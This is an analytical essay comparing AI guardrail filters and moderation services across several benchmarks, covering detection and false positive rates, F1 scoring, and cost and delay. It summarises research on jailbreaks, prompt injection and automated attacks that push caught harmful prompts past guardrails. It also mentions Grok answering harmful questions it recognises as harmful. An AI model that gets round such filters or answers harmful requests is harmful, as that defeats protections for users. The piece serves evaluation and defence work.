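Suppose a single filter gives each prompt a risk score s and blocks it when s is above an adjustable threshold t. Its detection rate is P(s > t | harmful) and its false positive rate is P(s > t | harmless), so lowering t never reduces either rate. This doesn't determine how much each rate rises, and it doesn't apply to two different filters, because one may score prompts more accurately than the other. Platform 2 could therefore outperform Platform 3 without contradicting it.

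Kumar and colleagues compared Azure Content Safety, Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails, OpenAI's moderation service, Guardrails AI and Enkrypt's own product, along with four general language models used as filters. Their attacks included public collections, very long jailbreaks and prompts known to have worked against leading models. Their harmless prompts included medical, legal and political questions that sound harmful. They report that stronger security "often comes at the cost of usability", which is weaker than their hypothesis that it always does. Tests of existing products could not establish that hypothesis, because a future filter might improve security without reducing usability.

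The consultancy Wavestone provides more direct evidence from running Bedrock Guardrails and Google's Model Armor at each of their sensitivity levels. Higher levels caught more attacks but also blocked more harmless prompts, and even the lowest level stopped most attacks. Hu and colleagues' results for Azure's output filter are consistent with these findings.

In some tests, though, making a filter stricter doesn't seem to make it block more harmless prompts. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compares 33 systems from 17 developers, including dedicated filters and general models used as filters. (An earlier conference version covered 28.) One of the 33, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, has a "controversial" label that users can count as either harmful or acceptable. Counting it as harmful raised detection from 82.3% to 94.9%, and the filter still blocked none of the 300 harmless prompts.

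The choice of prompts probably explains this. Waibl and colleagues left out borderline prompts and kept only clearly harmful or clearly harmless ones, so few of the harmless prompts would count as controversial. A test like this can't measure how much strictness increases wrong blocks on difficult prompts. Most of Unit 42's harmless prompts were just as easy, which makes Platform 3's many wrong blocks more surprising.

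Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used harder material in *GUARDSET-X*. They wrote more than 100,000 examples based on real safety policies in eight domains, such as finance and law, and paired unsafe examples with safe ones on the same topic. They tested 19 guardrails, including a permissive and a defensive version of NVIDIA's Aegis. The defensive version caught more harmful examples and had a higher F1 score in all 12 areas they report. In finance, for example, it caught 61% of harmful examples, while the permissive version caught 32%.

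F1 combines both kinds of error in one number. If TP is the number of harmful prompts caught, FP the number of harmless prompts blocked and FN the number of harmful prompts missed, then

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

Aegis scored better on a set in which about half the examples were harmful, so the additional harmful examples it caught outweighed any additional harmless ones it wrongly blocked. That might not be true on a service where harmful prompts are rare.

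F1 scores depend on the mix of harmful and harmless prompts in a test. With Unit 42's 123 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts, the input filters would score 0.69 on Platform 1, 0.93 on Platform 2 and 0.62 on Platform 3. With equal numbers of each and the same error rates, the scores would be 0.69, 0.95 and 0.90, moving Platform 3 from last place to second. Wavestone and Kumar and colleagues also rank products by forms of F1, so their rankings depend partly on the mix of prompts they collected.

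### Some filters are better, whatever the setting

BELLS-O offers the best evidence on this point because it reports detection and false positives separately and none of its authors sells a guardrail. Waibl and colleagues tested input filtering with 100 prompts from each of 11 categories of harm, plus the 300 harmless prompts, and ran nearly every system five times. The table shows some of the results.

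| System | Type | Harmful prompts detected, of 1,100 | Harmless prompts blocked, of 300 | Seconds per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B, strict | Dedicated filter | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.19 |
| gpt-oss-120b | General model | 93.5% | 0.3% | 0.72 |
| Lakera Guard | Dedicated filter | 89.6% | 20.3% | 0.21 |
| GPT-5.2 | General model | 89.5% | 0.3% | 1.04 |
| OpenAI moderation | Dedicated filter | 74.1% | 2.3% | 0.34 |
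| Llama Guard 4 | Dedicated filter | 70.4% | 2.0% | 0.29 |
| Azure Content Safety | Dedicated filter | 52.9% | 1.7% | Not measured |
| ShieldGemma-2B | Dedicated filter | 18.3% | 0.0% | 0.03 |

The products that detected the most did not block the most harmless prompts, so strictness is not the main difference between them. Of the 24 systems in this part of the test, 23 blocked fewer than 2.5% of the harmless prompts, while their detection rates ranged from 18% to 95%. Lakera Guard, the exception, blocked a fifth of the harmless prompts but had a lower detection rate than Qwen3Guard.

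Two filters that don't come from cloud platforms, PIGuard and Lakera Guard, performed even more like Platforms 2 and 3. On two collections of prompt injections (attempts to override an application's instructions), PIGuard detected 92.1% and wrongly flagged 0.3% of the harmless prompts, while Lakera Guard detected 95.6% and wrongly flagged 14.4%. Both collections are public, so either filter may have been trained on them. These results make Platform 2's result believable, and a customer who wants fewer wrong blocks doesn't necessarily have to accept many more missed attacks.

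A low detection rate can also come from limited coverage. Azure's filter detected 93% of the prompts about sexual content and 90% of those involving hate speech or self-harm, but only 13% of those about privacy and 7% of those about cyberattacks. These figures come from one run, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance. Microsoft seems to have built the filter for a few kinds of harm, and a stricter threshold would hardly help with the others.

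Kang and colleagues found something similar with their policy-based examples. Azure caught at most 13% of the harmful examples in any area and none in finance, while Bedrock caught between 27% and 80%. Unit 42 calls Platform 1 "permissive", but it sorts the missed prompts only by how they were disguised. Sorting them by subject too would show whether the filters were too lenient on every subject or missed particular kinds of harm.

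### Do the cloud providers' filters really differ?

Wavestone concludes that the guardrails from Amazon, Microsoft and Google perform about equally well overall, which seems to contradict Unit 42. In the first of its two tests, Wavestone used a public set of prompts, a third of them malicious, and left every product at its default settings. All three cloud products had F1 scores above 80%, but they made different errors. Azure blocked no legitimate prompts, and Bedrock caught the most malicious ones.

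For the second test, Wavestone used Promptfoo, a program that generates attacks automatically, and reported that each of the three products blocked between 95% and 97% of the attacks. Its test system placed a language model between the input and output filters. Wavestone doesn't say whether it counted that model's refusals as blocks. If it did, the refusals would have made the three figures more alike, as they did in Unit 42's combined totals.

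Wavestone's follow-up article, *GenAI Guardrails*, repeats the conclusion without new figures. Kang and colleagues' results make that conclusion hard to accept as a general rule. In cybersecurity, for instance, Bedrock caught 80% of the harmful examples and Azure 2%.

Default settings can also make a product look much worse than it is. In Wavestone's first test, Guardrails AI and NeMo Guardrails flagged every prompt as malicious, and LLM Guard flagged none. *Evaluating the Efficacy of LLM Safety Solutions* (Palit and Woods, 2025) rated LLM Guard one of the two best tools overall. The two tests may well have used different configurations. Testing at default settings is useful to customers who won't change them, but it doesn't show how well the product can perform.

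### Harmless prompts that look like attacks

Unit 42's harmless prompts, as it describes them, include no innocent role-play, so the test can't show whether a filter that blocks a role-play attack detected the harmful request or only the role-play. Waibl and colleagues tested this directly by putting 620 harmful and 100 harmless requests into the same kinds of disguise and still counting the disguised harmless requests as harmless.

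For a group of disguises that includes role-play, hypothetical questions and appeals to authority, Lakera Guard flagged 99% of the harmful requests and 94% of the harmless ones. The five dedicated jailbreak detectors flagged a median of 70% for both kinds of request, which means a typical detector was reacting mostly to the disguise. General models did much better and flagged a median of 86% of harmful requests and 17% of harmless ones.

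Platform 2's filters caught at least three-quarters of Unit 42's role-play prompts and blocked almost nothing harmless. The BELLS-O results give reason to doubt that the false positive rate would stay this low in an app that people use to write fiction or play games. A company running such an app would need to test the filters on its own users' harmless role-play.

Arguably, not all these blocks are errors, because some companies want a filter to stop any attempt to manipulate their model, even when the request inside is harmless. Waibl and colleagues' overall false positive rates also give a lot of weight to repetitive material. Lakera Guard's overall rate of 82% is an average over three sets of prompts, and in one of them all 836 harmless prompts contain the same sentence. On Waibl and colleagues' own, more varied set, its rate was 54%, which is still far too high for most public services.

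Difficult subjects can cause the same problem even when the prompts aren't disguised. Bedrock wrongly flagged 28% of Kang and colleagues' safe examples about the EU AI Act and caught 27% of the harmful ones. Azure wrongly flagged only 0.2% of the safe examples, but it caught just 1.3% of the harmful ones. Neither guardrail was much use on this subject, and a test with only easy harmless prompts would have made Bedrock look far better.

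### Using a general model as the filter

If dedicated filters react to surface features, a company could instead ask a general language model whether a prompt is harmful. Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, who work with the French AI safety organisation Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, tested this idea in BELLS, the predecessor of BELLS-O. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (2025) found that general models detected misuse better than the specialised products on the market.

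*The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, a post accompanying the study of the same name, reports that the model Grok can usually identify a harmful question but will still answer it when asked directly. A model's refusals are therefore a poor guide to how well it would work as a filter.

Palit and Woods, both at the University of Edinburgh, had a less favourable result with an older model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, which produced too many false positives to be usable as a detector. They tested it with attacks they wrote for four imagined applications, including a banking assistant and a tool that queries databases, and with a public set of 263 malicious and 399 harmless prompts.

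Newer models have probably narrowed this gap. Waibl and colleagues compared jailbreak detection in six pairs of models, each pair from the same family, and the newer or larger model flagged fewer harmless prompts in five of them. In one pair, GPT-5.4 was more lenient than GPT-5.2. It wrongly flagged 12.5% of harmless prompts, down from 15.9%, but its detection rate also fell, from 90.5% to 86.4%. In another, Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved on Sonnet 4.5 by both measures, wrongly flagging 14.4% of harmless prompts, down from 25.6%, and detecting slightly more attacks.

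BELLS-O no longer supports a general preference for either dedicated filters or general models. On plain harmful requests, the best dedicated filters matched the best general models and were typically about five times faster. On jailbreaks, general models balanced detection and false positives better, but GPT-5.2 took 1.25 seconds per prompt and cost about a dollar per 1,000 prompts. PIGuard took 0.21 seconds and cost about seven cents, but wrongly flagged 58.5% of the harmless prompts. Unit 42 measured neither delay nor cost, so its results can't show whether Platform 2's filters would be practical for a busy service.

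### Fixed prompts and interested testers

Waibl and colleagues object to scoring filters on JailbreakBench, the source of Unit 42's attacks, though they don't mention Unit 42. They argue that the benchmark's creators designed it to test language models, and that its prompts depend on the particular model used to find them. Kang and colleagues also describe it as a test of models, not guardrails. The misses Unit 42 recorded are still real, but the objection is another reason to test filters with attacks written to get past them.

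Kang and colleagues ran such attacks on the five most advanced guardrails in their comparison. They started with harmful examples that all five had caught, then used automated methods to add text meant to get them through. The share that got through ranged from 20% for WildGuard to 93% for one version of IBM's Granite Guardian. In March 2026, Unit 42 reported that filters that do well on fixed prompts can do much worse when the prompts are varied automatically.

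Prompts written by a language model can distort a comparison in another way. In the first run of BELLS-O, a small Mistral model detected about 97% of the harmful prompts and easily came first. A different Mistral model had written some of the prompts. When Waibl and colleagues had those paraphrased, the small model's score fell to 94%, while the other systems' scores barely changed. They suspect that it had been detecting the other Mistral model's writing style.

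Many of the testers also sell guardrails. Enkrypt AI included its own guardrail in its comparison. In *A Comparative Evaluation of AI Agent Security Guardrails*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) compare their company's product with those of Amazon, Microsoft and Lakera. Waibl and colleagues point out that the publisher of another comparison, the AI Guardrails Index, ranks its own products at the top of most categories.

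Independent testers have trouble getting access to guardrail tools. Palit and Woods found 13 security tools, nine of them closed-source, but could test only seven because the vendors of the other six did not take part. BELLS-O, the broadest of these independent comparisons, includes neither Bedrock Guardrails nor Model Armor, so it covers only one of the three big cloud providers' own filters.
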